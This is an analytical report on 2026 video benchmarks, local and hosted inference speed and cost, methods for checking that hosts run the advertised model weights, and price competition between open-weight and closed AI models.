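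Video-MME, from 2024, was the usual test of video understanding for two years. It has 900 videos, ranging from 11 seconds to an hour, and 2,700 questions with four possible answers each. The best models have little room left to improve on it. With subtitles, Moonshot AI reports scores of 90.0 for K3, 89.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 89.3 for GPT-5.5 and 86.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. The half-point gap between K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to luck in the choice of questions.

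A model can score well on such a test without using the video. For example, general knowledge of cooking is enough to guess that a chef adds garlic after the onions. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions without the video. Suppose a model gets 80% right with the video and 45% without it. Random guessing among four answers would give 25%, so 20 points came from clues in the wording or general knowledge, and the video added 35. Repeating the test with only the subtitles shows how much of that 35 came from the dialogue rather than the pictures.

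*Video-MME-v2* screened its questions by giving them to Gemini 3 Pro without the videos and removing those it could answer. The remaining 3,200 questions, on 800 mostly recent videos, have eight possible answers each. The screening may slightly disadvantage Gemini, because it removed questions that Gemini could guess but not those that only other models might guess.

The questions come in groups of four about the same video. In some groups, they cover different aspects of one skill, and a model with N correct answers scores (N ÷ 4)², so three correct answers score 56% instead of 75%. In other groups, each question builds on the one before, and correct answers after the first mistake don't count.

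| Model | Frames | With sound or subtitles | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | — | 90.7 | — |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 per second | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 512 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 1 per second | 38.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 37.0 | 26.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 36.1 | 27.3 |

Part of the gap with the human score comes from the scoring rule. Gemini 3 Pro answered 66.1% of all questions correctly. A model with an independent 66.1% chance of answering each question correctly would score about 49 in the groups that cover one skill. Gemini scored 50.8, so a right answer about a video hardly predicted whether the model would get the next one right.

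*Video-MME-v2* names Qwen3.5-397B as the best open-source model and classes K2.5 as commercial, though Moonshot AI publishes K2.5's weights. With 64 frames each, K2.5 beats Qwen by 36.1 to 30.6. If K2.5 had received one frame a second, the open-weight models might have trailed Gemini by less than ten points. *Video-MME-v2* also argues that open models depend more on text than commercial ones do, which holds for many small models but not for the largest. Without sound or subtitles, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B both lose about 23% of their score.

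This benchmark doesn't test a million-token window either. Nearly all its videos are under 20 minutes long, so each takes up at most 307,200 tokens at one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame.

### Does MiMo-V2.5 match Gemini 3 Pro?

When Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5, it said the model matches Gemini 3 Pro on video. No independent video test of MiMo-V2.5 seems to exist. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*, a page that collects published scores, lists the model at 87.7 on Video-MME, in the range of the best closed models.

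The claim may well hold on that test but not on a harder one. *WeMM-Video* (2026), a report on another open video model, lists Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash at 86.4 on Video-MME and the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B at 82.5, a gap of about 4 points. The gap grows to about 10 points on Video-MME-v2, where they score 55.6 and 45.3.

The closest thing to an independent check is the result for MiMo-V2-Omni, Xiaomi's previous multimodal model. It trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 10.8 points on Video-MME-v2 when both models had sound and the same frame rate. Xiaomi would have had to close that gap in one version. That isn't impossible, since V2.5 had a lot of new multimodal training, but the public evidence leans against the claim. Because Xiaomi published the weights, anyone with a suitable server could settle the question by running MiMo-V2.5 on Video-MME-v2.

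### A test that a buyer can run

A company that wants to use a model on its own files can learn more from a few days of testing than from any of these benchmarks:

1. Collect about 50 questions on private documents or recordings, with known answers. Avoid the wording of the source, make some questions depend on two distant passages, and include a few that have no answer.
2. Give the model only the pages or clips that contain the answer. This is the short baseline.
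3. Add other real files from the same archive until the input reaches 100,000, 300,000 and 900,000 tokens. The effective length is the longest input at which the model keeps, say, 85% of its baseline.
4. At each length, place the relevant material near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. A model can do well on average and still overlook the middle.
5. Repeat the questions without the images or video, and once more with only the text or transcript. If the score barely changes, the model isn't using the pictures, or the questions don't need them.

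The buyer should test with the same host, reasoning setting and frame rate it plans to use. With 50 questions, chance can shift a score by about ten points either way, so small differences between models don't show which is better. Asking the same questions at every length makes a decline easier to see. The runs in steps 3 and 4 use about 195 million input tokens, which would cost about $585 before output at the K3 list price Laurent gives, $3 per million.

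## Checking running costs from speed, prices and cost per task

Outsiders can estimate what a trained model costs in chips and electricity per answer by measuring how fast the published weights run, reading hosts' price lists and counting the tokens they are billed for. Meta claims that Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, and a few published numbers are enough to calculate its maximum possible speed on them.

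### Muse Spark Open on two Mac Studios

A model handles a request in two phases, which Willison, in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, explains. It first reads the whole input and fills the key-value cache. It can process many tokens at once in this phase, so the chip's calculating speed sets the pace. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token the chip has to fetch all the active weights from memory, and it does so little arithmetic with each one that it mostly waits for the memory. This puts a limit on writing speed:

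tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Each of Meta's two machines has 512 GB of memory and can read 1.2 terabytes a second. If each weight takes 8 bits, or one byte, then:

- memory for the weights: 816 GB of the 1,024 GB available
- bytes read for each token: 42 GB
- limit at one machine's bandwidth: 1,200 ÷ 42 ≈ 29 tokens a second

Whether the second machine raises this limit depends on how the owner splits the model. In a pipeline, one machine runs the first half of the layers and passes the result to the other, which runs the rest. With a single user, one machine is always idle, so the limit stays at 29. With tensor parallelism, each machine holds part of every layer and both read at the same time. This doubles the limit to 57, but the machines have to exchange results within every layer.

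Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) describes tests with a 4-bit version rather than an 8-bit one. It takes up about 493 GB, which is slightly too much for one machine because the calculation also needs memory. If the active weights shrink as much as the rest, the chips read about 25 GB per token.

| Set-up | Limit at 8 bits | Limit at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
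| Two machines, pipeline | 29 tokens a second | 47 |
| Two machines, tensor parallel | 57 | 95 |
| Four machines, tensor parallel | 114 | 189 |

Apple's best result, on four machines with 8,192 tokens of input, was 36.73 tokens a second, according to KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026). That is 19% of the limit, since each token took 27 milliseconds and reading the weights at full speed would take only 5. The other 22 milliseconds come to about a third of a millisecond for each of the model's 62 layers, and most of that time is probably spent exchanging results between machines and starting many small calculations.

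Meta gives no speed for its pair. Halving Apple's figure gives 18 tokens a second, but Fernandez (2026), in *Muse Spark Open*, warns against such scaling, because speed also depends on how the owner splits the model and how long the input is. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports that the developer Jeff Geerling ran another large model, the text-only Kimi K2 Thinking, at 21.6 tokens a second on two older Macs and only 28.3 on four. If Muse Spark Open scaled the same way, Meta's pair would run at about 28. A reasonable guess is between 18 and 28 tokens a second, which is faster than people read.

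No independent speed test of Muse Spark Open on Macs seems to exist, but owners have timed other models.

| Model | Machines | Precision | Tokens a second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | four M5 Ultra | 4 bits | 36.7 | KMUG |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (text only) | four M3 Ultra | — | 28.3 | AppleInsider |
| Kimi K2 (text only) | four M3 Ultra | — | 25 | Creative Strategies |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | one M5 Ultra | 6 bits | 96.5 | RigBase |
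| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | one M5 Ultra | about 2 bits | 28 to 114 | RigBase |

The K2 result depended heavily on the connection between machines. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports 5 tokens a second over a standard link and 25 with RDMA, which lets one machine read another's memory directly. Over the slower link, communication took at least 160 of the 200 milliseconds per token. Smaller models that fit on one machine avoid this delay. The Qwen result, from RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026), was measured with 128,000 tokens of code as input. In RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026), the DeepSeek model's speed varied fourfold over inputs from 1,000 to 195,000 tokens, so a speed reported without an input length is of little use.

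Even on one machine, memory bandwidth is only a rough guide to speed. In Tom's Hardware's tests, a Mac with twice the memory bandwidth of two competing computers was faster, but less than twice as fast.

Long inputs also delay the start of the answer. The DeepSeek test measured an input speed of about 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the first word of the answer to a million-token input would take more than eight minutes to appear, and Muse Spark Open would probably take longer.

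The pair is also expensive. Apple hadn't priced the 512 GB machine in October, but *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (Voorhees, 2026) notes that the 256 GB version with two terabytes of storage already costs over $11,000. If the pair costs $30,000 and writes 28 tokens a second nonstop for three years, it produces 2.65 billion tokens at about $11 per million. Electricity adds about $0.90 per million if each machine draws 300 watts and a kilowatt-hour costs 15 cents. According to Fernandez, hosts charge $4.25 per million output tokens for the same model. They also charge for input, which only takes a Mac owner time, and an owner who serves several people at once gets more tokens from the machines. Still, for most buyers the reason to choose the Macs would be privacy.

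### Speed per user and output per chip

Hosts can charge so little because they share each reading of the weights among many customers. A server that writes one token for each of a hundred users fetches a weight once and uses it for everyone who needs it. A mixture of experts complicates this, because different users' tokens go to different experts. Muse Spark Open sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer. If tokens choose independently, the share of experts that B users need at once is

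1 − (1 − 8/256)ᴮ

This comes to 3% for one user, 64% for 32 users and 98% for 128. The table applies this calculation to the 4-bit model on eight Nvidia B200 chips, which Fernandez says Hugging Face used for its test. Each chip reads about 8 terabytes a second, and the table assumes each rents for $5 an hour. The model uses about 17 billion weights for every token, and the other 799 billion are in the experts.

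| Users at once | Bytes read per step | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second per chip | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 GB | 2,500 | 320 | $4.40 |
| 8 | 119 GB | 540 | 540 | $2.57 |
| 32 | 318 GB | 200 | 800 | $1.73 |
| 128 | 485 GB | 130 | 2,100 | $0.66 |
| 512 | 493 GB | 130 | 8,300 | $0.17 |

These speeds are upper limits and the rents are lower limits, because the calculation leaves out the users' caches and the communication between chips. The caches matter most in the bottom row. If each of the 512 users has one gigabyte of cache, the chips read twice as much per step and everyone's speed halves. With million-token inputs, the server would run out of memory long before it reached 512 users.

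A server can run at a range of speeds, from fast, expensive service for a few users to slow, cheap service for many. *InferenceX Articles*, from SemiAnalysis, treats this as the basic trade-off in running models. SemiAnalysis' open-source benchmark compares hardware by plotting output per chip against interactivity, the number of tokens each user receives per second. A buyer can choose the speed that users need, say 50 tokens a second, and see which hardware produces the most per chip at that speed.

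Vendors tend to advertise the two ends of the curve, the highest total speed per chip and the highest speed per user. NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026) claims up to 50,000 tokens a second per chip and up to 600 per user on its GB300 racks. A customer who gets one of these speeds probably won't get the other. At $5 an hour per chip, 50,000 tokens a second would cost less than three cents per million tokens. The 50,000 figure probably includes input tokens, which chips process much faster than they generate output.

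Some developers sell a faster version of their model separately. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has as many active parameters as Muse Spark Open, and Artificial Analysis measured its normal speed at roughly 134 tokens a second (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*). Xiaomi also offers an "UltraSpeed" version that it says is up to 20 times as fast. That would be almost 2,700 tokens a second, which is above the table's maximum for a single user with exclusive use of eight chips. To reach that speed, Xiaomi would need more bandwidth than those eight chips provide, or a way to produce several tokens each time the weights are read, such as the small model that LMSYS added to K3 to guess upcoming tokens.

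MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, handles the trade-off by setting limits. In its offline test, the server gets all the requests at once and only total output counts. In its server test, requests arrive at random times, and the score is the highest request rate at which 99% of them stay within a maximum wait for the first token and for each later token. In a 2025 round, these limits were 6 seconds and 175 milliseconds for the text-only Llama 3.1 405B, which is just under six tokens a second. An interactive test with the smaller, text-only Llama 2 70B allowed 0.45 seconds and 40 milliseconds, or 25 tokens a second. A coding assistant needs faster output than six tokens a second, so a company building one can't rely on low costs measured at that speed.

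MLPerf also requires answers nearly as accurate as those of a reference version, so a company can't win by quantising the model so heavily that its accuracy drops sharply. Chip makers and server companies submit the results themselves and review each other's. They choose which machines to enter and tune them for weeks, so an ordinary host should expect somewhat lower speeds.

### What a finished task costs

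Customers pay per token, but they want finished work. Cost per task connects the two:

cost per task = (fresh input × price + cached input × price + output × price) ÷ success rate

Fresh input is text the host processes for the first time. Cached input is text whose key-value cache the host kept from an earlier request, which saves it most of the work. At launch, Moonshot AI's prices for K3 per million tokens were $3 for fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output, whatever the input length, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *Moonshot AI推出全球最大開源權重模型 Kimi K3 高性能低定價加速中美 AI 競賽* (2026).

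Suppose K3 works as an agent on a programming job. Over 23 steps, it reads 100,000 tokens of new material and writes 30,000. The agent software resends the whole history at each step, which adds up to about 1.5 million tokens of cached input. K3 succeeds 60% of the time.

- fresh input: 0.1 million × $3 = $0.30
- cached input: 1.5 million × $0.30 = $0.45
- output: 0.03 million × $15 = $0.45
- one attempt: $1.20
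- one success: $1.20 ÷ 0.6 = $2.00

If a host charged the full input price for repeated text, an attempt would cost $5.25 and a success $8.75. The cost of agent work can therefore differ by a factor of four between two hosts with the same advertised input and output prices. Customers should look for the cached price and check their bills to see how often they get it.

Dividing by the success rate assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that fails on a hard bug tends to fail on it again. The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking each attempt. On tokens alone, K3 is cheaper per completed task, at $2.00 against $3.33 for a model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. If each check takes $5 of a programmer's time, K3's cost rises to ($1.20 + $5) ÷ 0.6 = $10.33, while the other model's rises to ($3 + $5) ÷ 0.9 = $8.89. A high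 success rate saves more money when checking is expensive, which helps explain why companies keep paying for the best closed models.

Models with low token prices can lose their cost advantage by using more tokens. VentureBeat warned about this in September when xAI released Grok 4.7, a closed model with moderate prices and high token use. The effect is strongest for agents, because cached input grows with the square of the number of steps. With twice as many steps, the history gets twice as long and the software sends it twice as often, so cached input quadruples.

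Muse Spark Open's prices are a good illustration. Hosts charge $1.25 for fresh input, $0.15 for cached input and $4.25 for output, between 50% and 72% less than K3. If it did the job above with the same number of tokens and the same success rate, a success would cost about $0.80. If it needed 46 steps instead of 23, with twice the new material and twice the output, it would read about 6 million cached tokens:

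- one attempt: $0.25 + $0.90 + $0.26 = $1.41
- one success: $1.41 ÷ 0.6 = $2.34

That is more than K3's $2.00. The example shows that a model with prices at least 50% lower can still cost more per task if it takes more steps. The step counts are invented, so it doesn't show which of the two models is cheaper.

Measured costs avoid such guesswork. Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis put MiMo-V2.6-Pro at $0.13 per task on its Intelligence Index in September. Xiaomi charges $0.87 per million output tokens for the model, so it averaged at most about 150,000 output tokens per task, even if output accounted for the whole cost. A buyer whose tasks are ten times as long should expect to pay about ten times as much per task.

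### How images change the bill

Token prices are even less comparable for images. K3's input price is 2.4 times Muse Spark Open's, but if K3 turned a scanned page into 400 tokens and Muse Spark Open turned it into 1,000, K3 would cost slightly less per page.

The difference grows when an agent works from screenshots. Suppose it takes one at each of 100 steps and keeps them all in its history. At 1,000 tokens per screenshot, the agent sends 100,000 new image tokens and about 5 million cached ones. At K3's prices, these cost $0.30 and $1.49, for a total of $1.79. With 384 tokens per screenshot, DeepSeek's maximum, the total would be $0.69. But if the agent can no longer read small buttons and clicks the wrong ones, the extra failures may cost more than the smaller screenshots save.

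An hour of video at one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame comes to 921,600 tokens. At K3's prices, the input for the first question about it costs $2.76, and for each later one about $0.28 as long as the host keeps the video cached. A user with 20 questions would pay about $8 for input in one session, or about $55 over 20 different days if the cache expires between them.

A buyer can measure in a minute how many tokens a host bills for an image by sending the same question with and without the image and subtracting the two input counts on the bill. The test is worth repeating with a large image because some services shrink images first, which saves money but loses detail.

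### When prices reveal what serving costs

If competition between hosts pushes prices close to the cost of serving, we can use those prices to estimate costs that hosts keep secret. This works best when many independent hosts offer the same model under a permissive licence, at the same precision and similar speed, and keep their prices stable for months. Stable prices matter because a host can sell tokens at a loss for a while but not indefinitely.

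Muse Spark Open doesn't meet these conditions. Fernandez found identical prices at Together AI, Fireworks and OpenRouter, but OpenRouter only passes on requests to hosts, so it isn't a separate data point. Together AI and Fireworks use different software, so their costs are unlikely to match to the cent for fresh input, cached input and output. They are probably following Meta's prices. Enterprise DNA's *Muse Spark 1.2*, an automatically compiled directory entry that nobody there has reviewed, lists the same three prices for the closed model on which Muse Spark Open is based. The agreement that Meta requires from large hosts could also include a royalty. The prices therefore show what Meta's model sells for but are weak evidence of what it costs to run. With 128 users on a server, the lower limit on rent was $0.66 per million tokens, less than a sixth of the output price. Real costs are higher,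 but the gap leaves plenty of room for a margin or a royalty.

Prices can also be lower than running costs. A host may offer a discount to win customers, sell idle capacity at night for whatever it can get, or spend investors' money to grow. A developer may earn the money elsewhere, as Xiaomi does with phones and cars. An outsider can test whether a price is plausible without a subsidy by working out how busy the chips would have to be to cover their rent. At MiMo-V2.6-Pro's price of $0.87 per million output tokens, eight chips that together rent for $40 an hour must generate 46 million tokens an hour, or about 1,600 a second per chip. Based on the figures for Muse Spark Open, that takes at least 100 users at once. A busy service can manage this, and it also earns money on input, so the price doesn't prove that Xiaomi is selling at a loss.

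The price of MiMo-V2.5 is harder to determine. OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* (2026) first listed it at $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. A later version of the page lists it at $0.112 and $0.224, labelled "20% off". Removing the discount gives regular prices of $0.14 and $0.28.

| | First listing | Later, without the discount | Later, with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.40 | $0.14 | $0.112 |
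| Output | $2.00 | $0.28 | $0.224 |

The temporary discount accounts for very little of the fall in price. The regular output price dropped by 86% and the input price by 65%. Both listings have the same model name, release date, context window and description, which suggests that Xiaomi or its hosts changed the price but not the model. The listings don't prove this, but anyone can compare the April weights with the current ones, because Hugging Face keeps a dated history of every change to a model's files.

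If $2 had been close to the cost of serving the model, that cost would have had to fall sevenfold within months, on the same weights, for $0.28 to cover it. Better software could account for some of that drop, but Xiaomi more likely had a large margin at launch. The new regular prices also match those of MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the cheaper of Xiaomi's September models, and few customers would pay seven times as much for output from an older model. Xiaomi therefore probably cut the price because of competition, including from its own newer model. Stronger evidence that $0.28 covers the cost would be several independent hosts offering the model at that price for half a year, since they have no phone sales to offset losses.

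### Whether hosts run the model they advertise

A host can also charge less because it runs an altered model, for example one with fewer bits per weight. Moonshot AI published K3's weights at 4 bits, so a host has little room to reduce them further. Meta, by contrast, published Muse Spark Open at both 16 and 4 bits. According to Fernandez, the 16-bit version needs at least two terabytes of chip memory and the 4-bit version needs 700 GB. Two hosts can truthfully sell "Muse Spark Open" while running different versions, so a customer has to ask which one each host runs.

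Many differences are accidental. A host may format the conversation wrongly, ignore a setting, cut off long inputs or shrink images. These mistakes hurt customers and the developer's reputation, and Moonshot AI publishes a tool for finding them, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The first version, from September 2025, tested hosts of the text-only K2. It sent each host the same 2,000 requests, in which the model could either answer directly or call a software tool. It then checked whether the model called tools in about the same cases as on Moonshot AI's own service, and whether the calls had the required format. Most hosts scored above 95% for similarity, but three scored between 60% and 75%, mainly because their models called tools much less often, which can leave an agent describing a task instead of doing it. Moonshot AI later added tests of image input and long answers.

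The weakness of this design is that the reference is the developer's own service, which competes with the hosts. With open weights, an outsider can run the published files as an independent reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) do this in *Model Equality Testing*. They send the same prompts to a host and to a trusted copy, collect several answers to each prompt, and test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Single answers aren't enough for this test because a model's output is partly random.

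Their test compares the answers character by character. If k(x, y) measures how well two answers match, x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, and y and y′ are answers from the host, the distance between the two is

average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the models are identical, answers match as often across the two sources as within each, so the distance is zero apart from chance variation. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 50% of the time and the host does so 70% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy then match 50% of the time, two from the host 58%, and one from each 50%. The distance is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. The test then calculates how often identical models would produce a distance at least that large by chance.

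With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation, 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services that sold four text-only Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results. A difference may not mean worse answers, and the test can't show whether a host changed the model deliberately to save money or by mistake.

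A dishonest host could defeat this kind of test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests relying only on the text of the answers struggle with subtle changes, or with a host that swaps the model for only some requests. If the host in the example uses the altered model for one request in five, the distance in the formula shrinks to a twenty-fifth, from 0.08 to 0.0032, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and answer only those with the full model.

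Checking is much easier when the host shares more information. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues propose that the host and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. An honest host should then produce nearly the same tokens as the tester's own copy, with small differences due to rounding. With this method, they could detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. Hosts would have to cooperate, but honest ones have a good reason to, since they lose business to competitors that save money by lowering quality.

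Most customers will rely on published audits such as Artificial Analysis' Endpoint Accuracy Index. A tester using an ordinary benchmark needs about 1,700 questions for each service to detect a drop in accuracy from 80% to 76% four times out of five. Larger drops are easier to detect and can cancel a discount. If a host sells K3 for 20% less, an attempt at the programming job costs $0.96 instead of $1.20. But if the host's version succeeds 45% of the time instead of 60%, each success costs $2.13, compared with $2.00 at full price.

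## What prices, usage and share prices show about competition

Developers cut many prices in mid-2026, while strong open-weight models were appearing every few weeks. AI gets cheaper every year anyway, and closed developers also compete with each other, so the timing alone is only weak evidence for open-weight supporters' view that these releases caused the cuts.

### The price cuts of 2026

China's price war started in late May, seven weeks before Kimi K3. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and Xiaomi cut prices first, with Xiaomi cutting MiMo-V2.5's by 99%. The model's regular prices on OpenRouter fell by 65% and 86%, so the 99% probably refers to something narrower, such as cached input. In June, Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70% and MiniMax halved the price of its new M3. Alibaba offered half off Qwen3.7-Max, but only during a shopping festival, and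 ByteDance released a new, smaller video generator at half the price of its standard one. Analysts attribute the price war to falling serving costs and to how little the models differ in ability.

In July, by contrast, Moonshot AI raised its prices. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $0.95 and $4 for its predecessor, K2.6. K3's output tokens cost 17 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A developer that publishes weights can evidently still charge more when its model is better than other open-weight models, at least while few hosts can serve it.

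The American cuts came two weeks after K3 went on sale. The table gives prices per million tokens.

| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 → $0.20 | $6.00 → $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 → $2.00 | $15.00 → $12.00 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00, planned rise to $3.00 dropped | $10.00, planned rise to $15.00 dropped |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 → $4.00 | $30.00 → $20.00 |

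Luna's old prices come from Quartz (2026). The price cut for Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, was a promotion guaranteed for three months, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July price cuts to efficiency gains. It reports that Sol itself rewrote code, which lowered the cost of serving by 20%, and ran experiments that raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. If these gains multiply, the cost falls by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70), which would cover Terra's price cut of 20% but not Luna's of 80%. OpenAI mentions other improvements without giving numbers, but it had launched Luna only three weeks before the cut, and Luna's costs can hardly have fallen by 80% in that time. More likely, OpenAI started with a wide margin on Luna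 and gave up most of it.

Pressure from open-weight models is one possible reason for the cuts, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) cites it. The pattern of the cuts also fits this explanation, since OpenAI cut prices most on its cheaper models, which have many open-weight rivals, and did not cut Sol's price at first. Luna's new output price is the same as MiniMax's promotional price for M3, though that may be a coincidence.

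K3 in particular is a weaker explanation. Its closest rival in OpenAI's range was Sol, which scored two points higher on the Artificial Analysis index and was twice as expensive for output, yet Sol was the model whose price OpenAI left unchanged in July. OpenAI was also considering price cuts before K3 launched, and neither of the two articles cited here on those plans is about open weights. On 10 June, *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (Christy, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI might cut prices drastically to win customers from Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) added that OpenAI expected Anthropic to cut prices too, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

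Anthropic's decision is even harder to interpret. It launched Sonnet 5 in June at an introductory price and announced on 10 August that the price was permanent. It gave no reason, though The Stack noted that the announcement came less than two weeks after OpenAI's cuts. The saving is also smaller than the price per token suggests, because, as Willison pointed out, Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 did. A text that cost $3.00 to process as input with Sonnet 4.6 costs $2.60 with Sonnet 5, and would have cost $3.90 at the planned price.

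In July, Anthropic also reversed a plan to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and sell it only by the token, and kept it in the more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credited competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and perhaps to a lesser extent K3, an open-weight one. Closed rivals seem to me to matter more than open-weight models at the top of the market generally, while open-weight models probably matter more at the bottom.

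### How much would have happened anyway

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI study, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023.

At that rate, prices fall by about 14% in three weeks and by 80% in seven and a half months. Terra's cut is therefore not far from the trend, but Luna's is well beyond it.

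The comparison is imperfect because the trend consists mostly of new models replacing old ones. Developers used to leave the price of an existing model unchanged. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found only one case of a closed model changing price in data from April 2024 to November 2025. The cuts of mid-2026 therefore look like a change in behaviour.

Epoch AI's trend also can't show how prices would have moved without open weights, because it already includes whatever effect they had. OpenAI says that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of their price per task. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, a little faster than the trend. At Luna's original price, the figure would have been about 30%, only a 3.3-fold fall. Luna would have lagged behind the trend without OpenAI's decision about its margin.

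Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They calculated the price of running a whole benchmark on each model by multiplying its token price by the number of tokens it used, then tracked the models that offered the best score for the money. They assumed that competition between hosts keeps the price of open-weight models close to cost. On that assumption, the fall in open-weight prices, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, measures improvement in algorithms, and any faster fall among other models measures shrinking margins. The table applies this method to their published trends.

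| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| of which hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| of which algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| of which shrinking margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |

By this estimate, technology explains most of the fall, but the margin figures are very uncertain. For science questions, the 90% range is 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and 2.2 to 9.6 for open-weight models, so the true difference could be zero. A shrinking margin also doesn't show which competitor caused it, because competition from Google can reduce OpenAI's margin just as competition from DeepSeek can. But the method may understate the effect of open weights. Developers publish techniques along with their weights, and when a closed developer adopts one, the saving is counted as algorithmic progress.

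Closed models have often set the lowest price themselves. In Epoch AI's older data, the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 405B from July 2024, at $3.50 per million tokens. Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash reached that level in February 2025 for $0.18. The most quoted example from the new report involves only closed models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare OpenAI's o3, which needed 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, with Luna, which needed about four hundredths of a cent in mid-2026. (That is roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, when 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold, so the example is far from typical.)

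In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because the leading models are getting cheaper as well as better. The argument holds if closed developers can lower their costs as fast as free rivals do, but if they are lowering their margins instead, falling prices are a sign of the threat.

Estimates of the trend itself vary a good deal. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and matched them to benchmark scores. For 2025 and 2026, he gets the following results:

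- The same model, followed over time, got about 10% cheaper a year.
- At constant quality, prices fell by about 52% a year, or roughly half.
- The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens.

Zhu's halving is much smaller than Epoch AI's 13-fold drop, but the two track different prices. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu follows all models on sale, including ones that few people should still be buying. Zhu's index also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those with signs of contamination changes the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the whole effect, even though the ranking of models hardly changes. Comparisons between a price cut and the trend should therefore specify which measure of the trend they use.

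### Who uses open-weight models

A price cut by a closed developer is indirect evidence of competition from open-weight models. If those models are a real alternative, customers should also be switching to them. The best public data on switching comes from OpenRouter.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) used OpenRouter's daily figures for text models from May to September 2025. Open-weight models handled about 21% of the tokens and earned about 4% of the revenue. Weighted by use, they cost $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models, and scored about 90% as high on GPQA. In one week of September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million on the platform and DeepSeek's earned $76,000.

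By mid-2026, open-weight models had overtaken closed models in token share. The investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts them at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models. According to a Juniper Research report summarised in TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper*, the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fell from around 70% to around 30% within a year.

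The money moved much less. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that Chinese models filled eight of the top ten places by tokens in August but led spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of task. A rough estimate is possible from the token shares. If open-weight models still cost 16% as much as closed ones, as in 2025, then 69.1% of the tokens brings in

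0.691 × 0.16 ÷ (0.691 × 0.16 + 0.309) ≈ 26% of the revenue.
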